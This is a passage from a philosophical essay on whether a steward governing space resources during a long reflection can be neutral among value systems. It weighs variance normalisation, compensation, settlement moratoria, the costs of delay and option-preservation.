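The choice of unit greatly affects how total and average utilitarianism compare. The average view counts wellbeing per person instead of adding it up. If we assume that the stakes are equal under both theories in a world of one person, then in a world of billions they are enormous under the total view and tiny under the average view. The total view will then determine nearly every decision, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we instead assume that the stakes are equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will determine nearly every decision.

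The paper's remedy is the principle of equal say, under which theories with equal probability should have equal influence over decisions. Its preferred version is variance normalisation, which stretches or shrinks each theory's scores until they are equally spread out. For *n* options, a theory's normalised score for option *j* is

z(j) = [v(j) − m] / σ, where σ = √(Σ[v(j) − m]² / n).

Here *m* is the theory's average score and σ, the standard deviation, measures the spread of its scores. For the three arrangements above, *m* is 50 and σ is 8.16 for the expansionists, while *m* is 23.3 and σ is 12.47 for the preservationists.

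| Normalised score | Expansionists | Preservationists |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated settlement | 0.00 | −1.07 |
| Equal division now | −1.22 | +1.34 |
| Moratorium | +1.22 | −0.27 |

Compared with unregulated settlement, the moratorium is now worth 1.22 to expansionists and 0.80 to preservationists, so two gains that were equal as percentages are no longer equal. But variance normalisation does solve the problem of arbitrary units, because if the preservationists double all their scores, their σ doubles too and the result stays the same.

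It also has advantages over simpler methods. One such method gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options, much as the percentages do if zero stands for the worst outcome. The paper's counterexample is Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst option is ten billion lives of agony and whose best is ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Sophie could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Equal ranges would make one lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she would have to tell the truth.

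Another method equalises the distance from the average option to the best one. This magnifies any theory on which most options are fairly good and a few are terrible, which is roughly how suffering-focused people see the future. Equalising the distance from the worst option to the average magnifies theories on which a few options are far better than the rest, as many expansionists believe. A steward who picked either method for its simplicity would favour one of these groups. Variance normalisation, by contrast, treats mirror-image theories alike.

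The case for variance is still not conclusive. One of the paper's arguments measures a theory's influence by how far its scores are from those of a theory that is indifferent between all options. Ordinary straight-line distance leads to variance, but two other standard distance measures lead to other methods, including the equal range that fails Sophie. A second argument, based on voting power, supports variance only if voting power includes how much higher a theory scores the outcome when its preferred option wins. The paper recommends variance tentatively. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator on the project goes further, writing that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

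The same post reports that a normalisation method can't be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying, unless it is dictatorial or sometimes picks an option that is worse for everyone. The moratorium illustrates both weaknesses. Suppose the steward adds a fourth option that no one would choose, a botched rush into space that the expansionists score at 0 and the preservationists at 10. The expansionists' σ rises to 22.78, while the preservationists' falls slightly, to 12.25. The moratorium's advantage over unregulated settlement is now worth 0.44 to expansionists and 0.82 to preservationists, so the added option has changed which side gains more. If the expansionists pretended to find the botched rush no worse than unregulated settlement, their σ would drop to 7.07 and their measured gain would more than triple, to 1.41.

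MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to normalise over every choice a decision-maker might ever face, rather than over such a short list, with each choice weighted by the probability that person would have assigned it before seeing any evidence. They argue that normalising within each choice can produce circular advice (A over B, B over C, and C over A) and prevents a theory from treating some choices as more important than others. They admit that the broader method is much harder to use, and say they are offering a standard of correctness rather than a practical procedure. But a steward needs a practical procedure, and using this method would also mean adopting a single set of starting probabilities for everybody, although traditionalists and expansionists may disagree about those as much as they do about values.

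A more basic objection discussed in the paper is that people can be treated unfairly but theories can't. On this view, if a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we shouldn't inflate its claims for the sake of fairness. This objection has less force against a steward, who can be unfair to a value system's adherents. A more serious worry here is that an equal say gives both views equal influence over decisions but doesn't guarantee equal results. If the steward gives both views equal weight and adds their normalised scores, the moratorium comes first with 0.95, ahead of equal division with 0.12. Yet measured against either of the other two arrangements, the moratorium's effects on the two sides are unequal in those units. Variance normalisation could supply the numbers k₁ and k₂, but the steward would still have to equalise the effects.

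### Compensating the losers

The best defence of neutrality of effect is that a steward can use further policies to equalise the effects. Critics who point to the unequal effects of free speech, or of a moratorium, consider only one rule at a time. Patten's definition already allows for offsetting policies, and the idea has support in ordinary politics. In *What is Neutrality?* (2014), Pierik and van der Burg include "compensatory neutrality" among the interpretations they think liberals have neglected.

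Suppose the parties have accepted equal division as the baseline and percentages as the scale. The moratorium puts the expansionists 20 points up and the preservationists 20 points down. The steward now promises that certain regions will stay untouched whatever the reflection decides. Preservationists care most about old and undisturbed places, while expansionists mainly want volume, so each point the expansionists give up is worth two points to the preservationists. If the expansionists give up *x* points, the effects are equal when

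20 − x = −20 + 2x,

so x = 13.3. Each side ends up 6.7 points better off than under equal division, with a score of 46.7. In this case a steward can have equal effects and leave everyone better off.

The result depends on the exchange rate. If each point the expansionists gave up were worth only one point to the preservationists, x would be 20 and both sides would be back at 40. Compensation would then only cancel the moratorium's effects.

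Offsetting works only if the parties agree on a baseline and a scale, and if the steward can adjust the amount of compensation. Present-focused people, for example, lose from a long delay, but the steward can compensate them with more or less medical research while they are alive to benefit. With five parties, the steward also needs enough separate policies, as the correction to Iwasa's model suggested, and the policies' side effects complicate the calculation. Reserving regions for preservationists will also please many suffering-focused people, who see less settlement as less risk, so the steward must account for that before compensating anyone else.

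People who hold some views will accept no substitute for what they have lost. In Sadurski's example, someone who wants to become a priest in a militantly atheist state "will hardly be satisfied" by extra opportunities for sport, education or foreign travel. He thinks the state can still be neutral if it sticks to the resources that this particular ambition requires. Iwasa answers that letting people become priests is not neutral towards those who want an atheist community, because the state can't satisfy one side without sacrificing the other.

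Several of the steward's parties could be in the priest's position. A strict preservationist may hold that the first settlement beyond Earth is a wrong that no later reserve can make up for. A traditionalist may object that the steward is treating revealed truth as an open question, and may be insulted by an offer of money to put up with it. In the formula, all outcomes that contain the wrong get the same low score under such a view, whatever the steward adds in compensation. The steward must therefore either equalise effects by hindering everyone else or give up the rule.

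Compensation can also help one side in the dispute. Raz distinguishes narrow neutrality, which covers only things the parties want because of their conflict, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything useful in it. A country that sends weapons to one side in a war violates both, while one that keeps sending food to one side violates only comprehensive neutrality. Raz thinks conflicts over the good life are comprehensive, because people's whole lives go into pursuing it. Sadurski replies that many such conflicts are about something specific, such as obscenity laws. Conflicts between value systems over the future fit Raz's description better, since almost anything people own can help them shape it. If the steward compensates the preservationists with money, they can spend it on campaigning. That may change how the reflection ends, and therefore the forecast on which the steward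 based the payment.

### An incomplete ideal

Iwasa's title is too strong if it is meant to cover neutrality of effect. The definition is consistent, since the moratorium satisfies it exactly if effects are measured in percentages relative to a baseline of unregulated settlement. A steward could also meet it by compensating the losers, given an agreed baseline, an agreed scale and parties willing to trade. But when a party accepts no substitute for what it loses, the steward may be able to achieve equal effects only by leaving everyone at the baseline. If the baseline is unregulated settlement, that means having no long reflection.

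The definition is incomplete without a baseline and a scale, though, and choosing them carelessly can make it useless. Any set of rules has equal effects when it serves as its own baseline, because every difference is then zero. A steward who could choose the baseline after writing the rules could therefore call any rules neutral.

An ideal of equal effects that doesn't specify a baseline can't guide a steward even approximately. Suppose the steward gives up on perfect equality and prefers the arrangement with the smallest gap between the two sides' gains, in percentage points. If the baseline is unregulated settlement, the moratorium has a gap of 0 and equal division has a gap of 40, so the steward should choose the moratorium. If the baseline is equal division, the moratorium has a gap of 40 and equal division has a gap of 0, so the steward should choose equal division. To choose between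 these baselines, the steward must first say what each party was entitled to before any rules existed, and the expansionists and preservationists already disagree about that.

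## Leaving resources unused while humanity decides

A steward who can't say what each party was entitled to before the rules existed might prefer to hand out nothing. The simplest holding rule bars everyone from claiming or using resources beyond a set boundary until the reflection ends. That boundary could be Earth's orbit, the asteroid belt or the edge of the solar system. The rule looks even-handed because it applies the same terms to everyone, and because an asteroid that nobody mines this century will still be there in the next.

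### Proposals to delay settlement

In his August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposed several rules of this kind, including outright bans, a requirement of multilateral approval, and weaker measures such as widespread norms or non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration. Some agreements could take effect only if an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration in AI progress) has begun. For resources beyond the solar system, he suggests adding a clause to any new space law or treaty that requires international agreement before anyone travels there or claims to own anything there. Another version would allow such trips only if inspectors had verified that their purpose was scientific. He thinks advocates might get such a clause adopted without much resistance.

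Besides the danger that an early grab could give one party lasting dominance, MacAskill worries about the likely default, "seizers keepers", where whoever takes a resource first holds it indefinitely. The United States is already very permissive about private extraction, and it is unclear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty. MacAskill thinks the world will probably not choose to delay.

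Other writers give further reasons to wait. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, humanity may find it much harder to agree on a period of reflection afterwards. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* argues from the history of moral error that whoever gets to space first will probably make serious moral mistakes. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that in a galaxy with hundreds of thousands of independent settlements, someone would eventually be able to release self-replicating machines or trigger some other disaster that could destroy them all. This last argument should worry even expansionists, but it supports waiting until a galactic government is possible, which could happen long before or long after anyone works out what is valuable.

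### What waiting costs

Waiting has a physical price, because the expansion of space is accelerating and carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast this happens. He calls the region that we could still affect, travelling or signalling at up to the speed of light, the affectable universe. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years that contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Since a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the fraction lost each year is about

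3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion.

Ord puts this at roughly one part in five billion, or three galaxies a year. The proportions are much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier estimated, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), how many potential lives are lost through delay. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which he takes to have about 10¹³ stars. If each star powered a computer performing 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at once. Each century of delay would therefore lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ per second. Even if we count only biological humans, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

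The table applies Ord's and Bostrom's rates to longer delays.

| Delay | Share of affectable universe lost | Galaxies lost | Potential lives forgone in the Virgo Supercluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 | 10³⁶ |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 (0.0002%) | 30,000 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 1,000,000 years | 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) | 3 million | 10⁴² |

Despite these enormous absolute losses, neither philosopher recommends haste. Bostrom reasons that because galaxies last for billions of years, a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Ord, who also makes the point in *The Precipice*, thinks the relative loss is what matters, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the quality of what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in five billion.

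To see how low this bar is, let *p* be the chance that the future goes well without a delay, *d* the amount by which waiting raises that chance, and *f* the fraction of the universe lost. Waiting is better if

(p + d) × (1 − f) > p,

which for small numbers means that *d* must be greater than about *p* × *f*. With *p* at 50% and a delay of 10,000 years, *d* only has to exceed one in a million.

The starlight wasted while humanity decides may add little to the total loss from waiting. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass. A civilisation able to do that would lose relatively little by letting the stars burn in the meantime. All these figures assume the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion of space stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on how many galaxies people could eventually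 reach. If it accelerated strongly enough, it would tear galaxies apart and leave much less time for anything.

The argument for patience is weaker during a long reflection, because Bostrom's utilitarian waits to reduce existential risk, and the long reflection starts only after humanity has made that risk very low. Further waiting is justified only if it improves decisions enough to outweigh what is lost in the meantime. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that it will, because humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers. But people who are sure of their values will judge the decisions by those values. Expansionists may expect to learn little from the reflection and fear that it will end with a permanent ban on settlement. If 10,000 years of waiting raised the chance of that outcome by one percentage point, their expected loss would be about 1% of the future they hoped for, or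 5,000 times what they would lose from galaxies receding out of reach during the wait.

The economist Robin Hanson gives them some grounds for this fear. In passages quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take something worth calling a "world government". People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

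### How waiting affects the five value systems

Preservationists get what they want while the moratorium lasts, but its value to them depends on how they value an untouched universe. For those who add up value over time, 10,000 untouched years are a tiny part of the billions of years that planets and stars will last, just as 30,000 galaxies are a tiny part of 20 billion. They gain substantially only if the moratorium makes permanent preservation more likely, which it might do by making an empty solar system seem normal. Other preservationists think that settling another world is wrong in itself, so in their view each generation that refrains does what it ought to do.

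Expansionists lose little directly by waiting, and the final decision matters far more to them. But a moratorium could also weaken their position in the debate. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that ideas spread partly by helping their adherents survive and have children. This advantage would shrink in a world without space settlement or much population growth. People could still choose ideas for good reasons, but ideas would also spread because they were fun to believe or because believers shamed everyone else. The author thinks war and commerce have kept such ideas in check. In a passage the post quotes, MacAskill answers that a society's higher fertility or faster growth doesn't make it morally superior. That seems right, but expansionists would still lose an advantage. Whether the steward has hindered them depends, as before, on the baseline.

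Present-focused people may lose the most, depending on how long they expect people alive today to live. Bostrom discussed a similar group in 2003, utilitarians whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will survive long enough to use the resources of other stars, this group loses almost nothing from a ban on claiming those stars. But if there is even a 1% chance that medicine will keep some of them alive that long, they have an enormous personal interest in moving quickly. They would have to weigh the risk of dying in a global catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age while they wait for safety.

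*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) quantifies this view. The paper is about when to launch AI far more capable than people, but its arithmetic applies to any delay in life-saving technology. About 170,000 people die every day, and at that rate deaths would equal the number of people now alive in about 130 years. If medicine could hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person's remaining life would rise from about 40 years to about 1,400. So if a 10,000-year moratorium held back that kind of medicine, present-focused people would lose nearly everything they care about.

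A moratorium on space resources needn't hold back research on ageing, which can be done on Earth. Present-focused people would lose heavily if the steward also restrained growth or technology on Earth, or if the research turned out to need energy and materials from space. The steward can therefore spare them much of this loss by choosing carefully what to restrict.

People who focus on reducing suffering have reasons to want either a longer or a shorter wait. Bostrom counts forgone lives on the assumption that they would be worth living. If one in a billion were a life of agony, each second of delay would hold off 10²⁰ such lives. A pause would also give people time to decide whether the owner of a star system may create beings that suffer terribly. MacAskill raises this question, which "seizers keepers" would leave to the owners. One participant in the forum discussion of Hanson's critique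 goes further and would rather risk endless reflection than uncontrolled change that might lead to suffering on a vast scale.

On the other hand, humans and animals are suffering now, and unused resources can't help them. And if settlement goes ahead unchanged after 10,000 years, the delay will have reduced total future suffering by only a minute fraction. The suffering-focused case for waiting therefore depends mostly on the chance that reflection will lead to a ban on settlement or strict limits on what settlers may do.

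A moratorium would affect traditionalists differently depending on their tradition. Many need nothing from space to worship or raise families as they think right, and a slower pace of change might help them keep their children in the tradition. Others may believe that humans have a duty to spread throughout space. A moratorium would also prevent traditional communities from settling around other stars, where they could live years away from anyone who wanted to challenge their beliefs.

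### Sharing, borrowing and setting aside

The steward could instead give everyone an equal provisional share of space resources and revise the shares when the reflection ends. MacAskill lists some difficulties, including what to do about future generations, digital people and people who don't value owning a distant star. Dividing resources equally among people also favours the value system with the most adherents, but splitting them equally among value systems favours the one with the fewest.

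Growth causes more trouble than the initial division. Imagine that expansionists and preservationists each receive half of the asteroid belt. The preservationists leave theirs alone, and the expansionists build an economy that grows by 3.5% a year. It will be 31 times its original size after a century and 973 times after two. By the time the steward wants to revise the shares, the expansionists will have built cities, and reducing their share may mean evicting people. The steward could prevent this by forbidding the owners to use their shares, but that would be a moratorium in which the resources already had owners.

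People focused on the present could benefit from shares by selling their claims to distant galaxies and spending the money on medical research. But an expansionist will not pay much for a claim that the steward might later cancel, so this works well only if the shares are permanent.

A different rule would let people use whatever they can put back as they found it. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, give reasons to doubt that this would permit much use. Recycling is never completely efficient, and burned rocket propellant can't be recovered. Materials built into habitats are hard to recover because residents will object to having their homes recycled. Elvis and Milligan also leave open whether a restored environment counts as wilderness. A preservationist who values a crater because nothing has disturbed it for three billion years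 would presumably say that a restored crater doesn't.

Sunlight is the best candidate for restorable use, because collectors near the sun would take only light that would otherwise escape into space, and people could dismantle them afterwards. Yet MacAskill fears that the sun's output could let one party outgrow all the others. A rule based only on whether people could restore the physical surroundings might therefore allow the most dangerous use of space and forbid a small mine on an ordinary asteroid. It would favour whoever was quickest to turn the energy into knowledge, wealth or weapons, which they could keep after the collectors were dismantled.

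Elvis and Milligan propose a one-eighth principle, under which humanity may use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential, and must leave the rest as wilderness. They chose an eighth because people tend to notice exponential growth too late. An economy that has used an eighth of its resources is three doublings from using everything. At 3.5% growth each doubling takes 20 years, so humanity would have about 60 years to stop the growth after reaching the limit. They want people to adopt the principle early, before anyone has a vested interest in breaking it. A steward could give the same reason for setting limits at the start of the reflection.

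Under this rule, present-focused people could have plenty of material and expansionists could make a start, because an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. Preservationists would keep most of the solar system, though not in the condition that the strictest of them want. Elvis and Milligan mainly aim to avoid exhausting the resources, and their "wilderness" allows visitors and some human impact. They don't insist on protecting seven-eighths of every object, so the steward could direct miners to ordinary asteroids and away from unusual places, but mining would still permanently alter the eighth that was used.

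The reserve does less for suffering-focused people, because it limits how much material settlers use but not how they treat one another. It also suits a short reflection better than a long one. Elvis and Milligan estimate that an economy growing at 3.5% would reach the limit after about 400 years. If the reflection lasted 10,000 years, the economy would have no fresh materials for the other 9,600, and expansionists would again face a moratorium.

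### Can people take back a decision to wait?

Defenders of a moratorium can argue that it is neutral because it is reversible. After reflection, humanity could still either mine the asteroids or preserve them unspoiled. Settlement doesn't keep both options open, since people can't restore an untouched world or easily remove the population of a settled one.

This is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't make waiting neutral. A steward can keep an asteroid in reserve, but can't recover the years that pass, the people who die or the galaxies that move out of reach in the meantime. These permanent losses also fall very unevenly. Over 10,000 years, expansionists lose 0.0002% of the affectable universe, while present-focused people could lose nearly all of what they value. The moratorium counts as reversible only if it is judged by the resources that remain, and that measure leaves out the deaths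 of everyone now alive.

Ord's point about relative losses has the same limitation. It is a good answer to an impatient expansionist, who wants as much value as possible across the whole universe and can make up the loss from delay with a tiny improvement later, but it doesn't answer parents whose child is dying of a disease that faster progress would have cured. They can understand the proportions correctly and still object, because they care about a particular person, whom a slightly better future in twenty billion galaxies won't bring back.

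Hanson's argument suggests that waiting could cause another kind of loss. Over thousands of years, people could change so much that nobody wants to use the asteroids, even if every one is still in place. Preservationists may see this change as moral progress, while expansionists may attribute it to people growing up under the conditions preservationists preferred. The steward could not tell which side was right by examining the resources.

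A total moratorium therefore seems harder to defend than a rule that varies with distance. Banning claims beyond the solar system would prevent most of the permanent land grabs that worry MacAskill. Expansionists would lose very little over the first million years, and present-focused people would lose little unless they had a real prospect of living long enough to reach other stars. Within the solar system, materials and energy from space could help people who are alive now. The main danger there is that one party will come to dominate the rest, which the steward could address by capping each party's share instead of leaving everything unused.

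Preservationists would object that this compromise destroys irreplaceable things. A total moratorium would have left the asteroids as they were, at least until the reflection ended. The steward could reply that human lives matter more than untouched asteroids, and most people would agree. But that would mean ranking one value system above another, which neutrality of justification forbids.

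## Keeping options open and building general-purpose means

A steward that allows mining in the asteroid belt may be accused of ranking human lives above untouched rock. It can reply that it is only building up the wealth and knowledge humanity will need whatever it decides, while keeping as many choices open as possible. Parents reason similarly when they teach a child to read before the child has any plans. But these two aims can conflict. Building up means often closes options, as mining an asteroid rules out leaving it untouched, and keeping every option open may require people to do without those means.

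### From personal to societal primary goods

People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance can't ask for whatever would serve their own conception of the good. Rawls supposed that they would ask instead for primary goods, the social conditions and all-purpose means that people generally need to form and pursue such a conception. *Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning 1990) lists these as the basic liberties, freedom of movement and choice of job, the powers that come with responsible posts, money and property, and the social conditions that support self-respect. Rawls assumed that any rational person would want more of them rather than less.

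MacAskill's essay on viatopia for Forethought applies the idea to whole societies. "Societal primary goods" are things that would benefit a society whatever futures its people are aiming for. He suggests five:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other contests that destroy value
- the ability to gain from trade
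- very low catastrophic risk

MacAskill calls the list provisional and doesn't claim that a steward who supplied these goods would be neutral. Readers might still infer neutrality, because providing something that every value system can use seems to take no side.

### The charge of individualism

In his 1973 review of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, Nagel objected to the primary goods as well as the veil. He argued that the goods are "not equally valuable in pursuit of all conceptions of the good" (quoted in Lehning). Money and a free choice of job are very useful to someone with a private plan of life, but less useful to someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, because no one can buy such a society with their own share of income. Adrian Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism* summarises Nagel's concern that when the veil lifts, people may find they have agreed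 to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

Adina Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), made a similar objection using the example of a socialist. If the parties behind the veil always prefer more wealth to less, they will help create a society built on that preference. Someone who then discovers she is a socialist will find that society unacceptable. She could give away her own share, but that would not change how everyone around her lives.

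Rawls replied to such criticisms in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He argued that the preference for more goods belongs to the imaginary parties, who don't know what they will want. Real citizens can want very little, and churches and communes can own property together. He also denied that a fair set of goods must be equally useful to every conception of the good. Kymlicka likewise thinks the charge of individualism misreads liberal theory, and a monastery does need land, buildings and free time as much as a business does.

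These replies seem good enough for a state that gives each citizen a share of income. But by 1980 Rawls had made the list depend on a particular ideal of the person, as a free and equal citizen with a higher interest in being able to form and revise a conception of the good. A traditionalist who sees such revision as a temptation has no obvious reason to accept that ideal.

The replies work less well for a steward. Piper notes that Nagel and Schwartz both treat the parties as people with continuing lives, who can regret what they chose. This may misread a thought experiment, but the people under a steward do have continuing lives, and they already know what they value. One faction also can't decline a societal good on its own, the way a monk can refuse a salary. If humanity acquires the power to settle the galaxy, preservationists can't refuse that power on everybody's behalf.

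### Useful to a society, dangerous to a faction

MacAskill's definition is easiest to accept for a society with a single aim. If everyone were a preservationist, better technology would still be useful, for example to deflect asteroids from Earth or detect forbidden launches. But technology may not benefit every party in a divided society, where each must consider what its rivals will do with it.

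Suppose the steward is deciding whether to build up heavy industry in space before the reflection ends. Preservationists score the possible results out of 100, using figures invented for this example.

| | Preservationists get their way | Expansionists get their way |
|---|---|---|
| Without heavy industry | 90 | 60 |
| With heavy industry | 95 | 10 |

Industry helps them slightly if they win, because they can patrol what they have protected. If they lose, it lets the settlers reach far more places. With a probability *q* of winning, preservationists should want the industry only if

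95*q* + 10(1 − *q*) > 90*q* + 60(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. Expansionists are in a different position. If industry raises their score from 30 to 90 when they win, and they score zero either way when they lose, they should want it however small their chance of winning. So the same asset is a gain for one side at any odds and a threat to the other at most odds.

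Abundance raises the same problem because it makes settlement easier. Suffering-focused people also worry that someone might use technological capability to create vast numbers of miserable minds. The ability to trade is more widely useful, but a strict preservationist who will accept no substitute for an untouched world has nothing to offer in exchange.

Low catastrophic risk comes closest to something everyone wants, if "catastrophe" means something like mass death. If it means losing humanity's long-term potential, people have to agree on what that potential is for. Expansionists might count a permanent ban on settlement as a catastrophe, while preservationists would welcome it.

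A steward could try to correct for these differences. Amartya Sen criticised Rawls for overlooking how much people vary in their ability to turn goods into real freedom. Someone who can't walk, for example, may need far more money than others to get about. Lehning agrees with Sen that a neutral state should consider what people can do with their goods, and thinks this rescues neutrality. But Larry Alexander and Maimon Schwarzschild, whose 1987 article Lehning discusses, concluded that there is no neutral way to measure holdings of resources.

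Value systems also differ in how much they can do with a given good. A steward who counts only the goods will overlook that abundance helps expansionists more than preservationists. Sen's remedy would be to equalise what each view can achieve with the goods, but the steward would then be pursuing equal effects again, and would need a baseline and a scale for comparison.

### Counting options

The steward might do better to focus on preserving options, which MacAskill lists separately, among the conditions that help a society steer. It seems possible to measure how many options people have without saying which ones are good, and economists have tried to do this. They call the options available to someone an opportunity set and rank these sets by how much freedom of choice each offers.

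Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

1. Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. A set with two different options offers more freedom than a set with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

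If the ranking is also transitive (when A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), the axioms imply that a set with more options offers more freedom and that sets of equal size offer equal freedom.

A short case shows why. By the first axiom, {a} ties with {b}, so adding c to both gives a tie between {a, c} and {b, c}. Likewise, {c} ties with {d}, so adding b to both gives a tie between {b, c} and {b, d}. Therefore {a, c} ties with {b, d}, although they share no elements. By the second axiom, {a, b} beats {a}, so adding c to both makes {a, b, c} beat {a, c}. Repeating these steps extends the result to finite sets of any size.

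The result is hard to accept as an account of freedom, because it implies that someone who can travel in a blue car or a red car has as much choice as someone who can travel by car or by train. Sen objected that it also implies three dreadful options give as much freedom as three wonderful ones. Both criticisms are reasons to reject an axiom. But a steward that accepted all three axioms would still have trouble, because somebody has to list the options first. Ryan (2012) introduces this list in *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides on these rankings, with the words "We take this as given."

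Suppose the steward must choose between building up space industry and waiting. If it builds, humanity will later be able to choose cities on other planets, habitats in orbit, or computers running digital minds, but will no longer be able to leave the solar system untouched. If it waits, humanity will later be able to choose cities on other planets, a solar system left untouched and studied only by telescope, or one left untouched except for visiting probes. The number of options under each policy depends on which differences count.

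| Differences that count | Build | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only settled or untouched | 1 | 2 |
| Also the kind of settlement | 3 | 2 |
| Also the kind of preservation | 1 | 3 |
| Both kinds | 3 | 3 |

The steward can't decide how many options there are without deciding which differences between them matter, and that is a value judgement. An expansionist may see an enormous difference between a city and a population of digital minds, but almost none between two empty solar systems. A strict preservationist may think that sending even one probe makes an enormous difference, but that all settlements are equally disastrous.

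Counting every physical difference would avoid the judgement but make the count useless. Two cities that differed only in the colour of their roofs would be separate options, and technology that can rearrange matter would almost always score highest. The steward could instead count any difference that at least one party cares about. That seems fairer, but it rewards a party for drawing more distinctions, much as giving every school of thought an equal slot would reward expansionists for splitting into ten schools.

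Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) compares counting options with a rule based on the range they span. The range rule would explain why a car and a train offer more choice than two cars. But measuring range requires saying how far apart the options are, and the expansionist and the preservationist disagree about that too.

If one policy leaves open every option that another does and at least one more, it preserves more options however they are counted. The steward can use this to reject pointless destruction, such as burning the only copy of an archive. But few large decisions allow such a clear comparison, and an extra option isn't always welcome. For example, people who fear that someone will fill a galaxy with suffering would rather nobody had that option.

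### The child's right to an open future

Philosophers have examined keeping options open most closely in the case of children. In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that children have "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for them until they can exercise them. In his example, cutting off a two-month-old's legs would violate in advance the right to walk down a public pavement, even though the baby can't walk yet. Feinberg also claimed that children should grow up with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible" (quoted in Joseph Millum, "The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future", 2014).

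Feinberg's test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade (Bandman 2001, *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*). Longer schooling would presumably open many careers to these children. It might also make it harder for them to live wholeheartedly as Amish farmers, in which case it would not simply add to their options. Kyla Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, adds that an Amish upbringing succeeds only if the children eventually live by Amish values of their own accord. Critics who say these children lack "access to options" therefore need to explain what access means beyond living by values one endorses.

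Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that a fully open future is neither possible nor clearly desirable. Every upbringing closes some possibilities. For example, a child who samples a dozen hobbies will probably not become a concert violinist, and one who visits a different place of worship each week learns about many religions without growing up in any of them. Parents who choose breadth are making a judgment about what sort of childhood is good. A steward who raises a generation to compare all five value systems makes a similar judgment, and traditionalists will notice that it isn't neutral.

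Millum reaches a related conclusion by taking Feinberg's maximum literally. In one of his cases, a sect admits only people it baptised as infants, and a father turns down a free baptism for his daughter. This closes an option she would have had as an adult, but it seems absurd to say he has violated her rights. In another, a mother takes a good job in a new city, where her son's school offers no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. She also seems to have done nothing wrong.

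Most defenders of the right therefore favour a more moderate version. Mianna Lotz, in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006), wants parents to help provide a range of options that are feasible and valuable. This is more sensible than a maximum, but deciding which options are valuable requires the judgement that openness was supposed to avoid. Millum similarly objects that moderate versions in general need other moral considerations to determine which options matter, and that the right then adds nothing to those considerations. His *No right to an open future* (2025) goes further, arguing that talk of the right only obscures what is at stake.

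The objection is stronger against a steward than against parents. A child will normally grow into one adult who can use or ignore the options, and few people object to that adult having the final say. Humanity won't become a single decision-maker, so when the reflection ends, some people will use options that others wanted closed. The present parties also already have convictions, so a steward who treats them as children without settled plans denies something they believe about themselves.

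Millum also distinguishes capacities from options, which is more helpful to the steward. Feinberg's baby would lose the capacity to walk, which is much worse than losing some particular walks. Similarly, a steward could protect humanity's capacity to think, argue and carry out a decision without trying to preserve every possible decision. A plague that killed most people would damage that capacity, but the loss of one asteroid would not, though it would close an option that some preservationists care about.

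Openness can also become a goal in itself. One reader, commenting on the viatopia essay in Forethought's newsletter, suggested that a society should perhaps keep its options open forever. Such a society could never promise preservationists that a region would stay untouched, or tell traditionalists that a question was settled, because either commitment would close an option. Several of the parties reject permanent openness as a destination.

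### A rich culture for later generations

Dworkin offered a different way to provide for people whose values nobody yet knows. In his essay "Can a Liberal State Support Art?", he distinguished the works a culture produces from the structure that makes them possible and gives people ways of valuing them. Language is part of this structure. People whose language had lost the vocabulary and forms of the novel couldn't choose to write one, and might not know what they were missing. Dworkin thought a liberal state could protect a rich and diverse structure for later generations without ruling on which books or lives are best.

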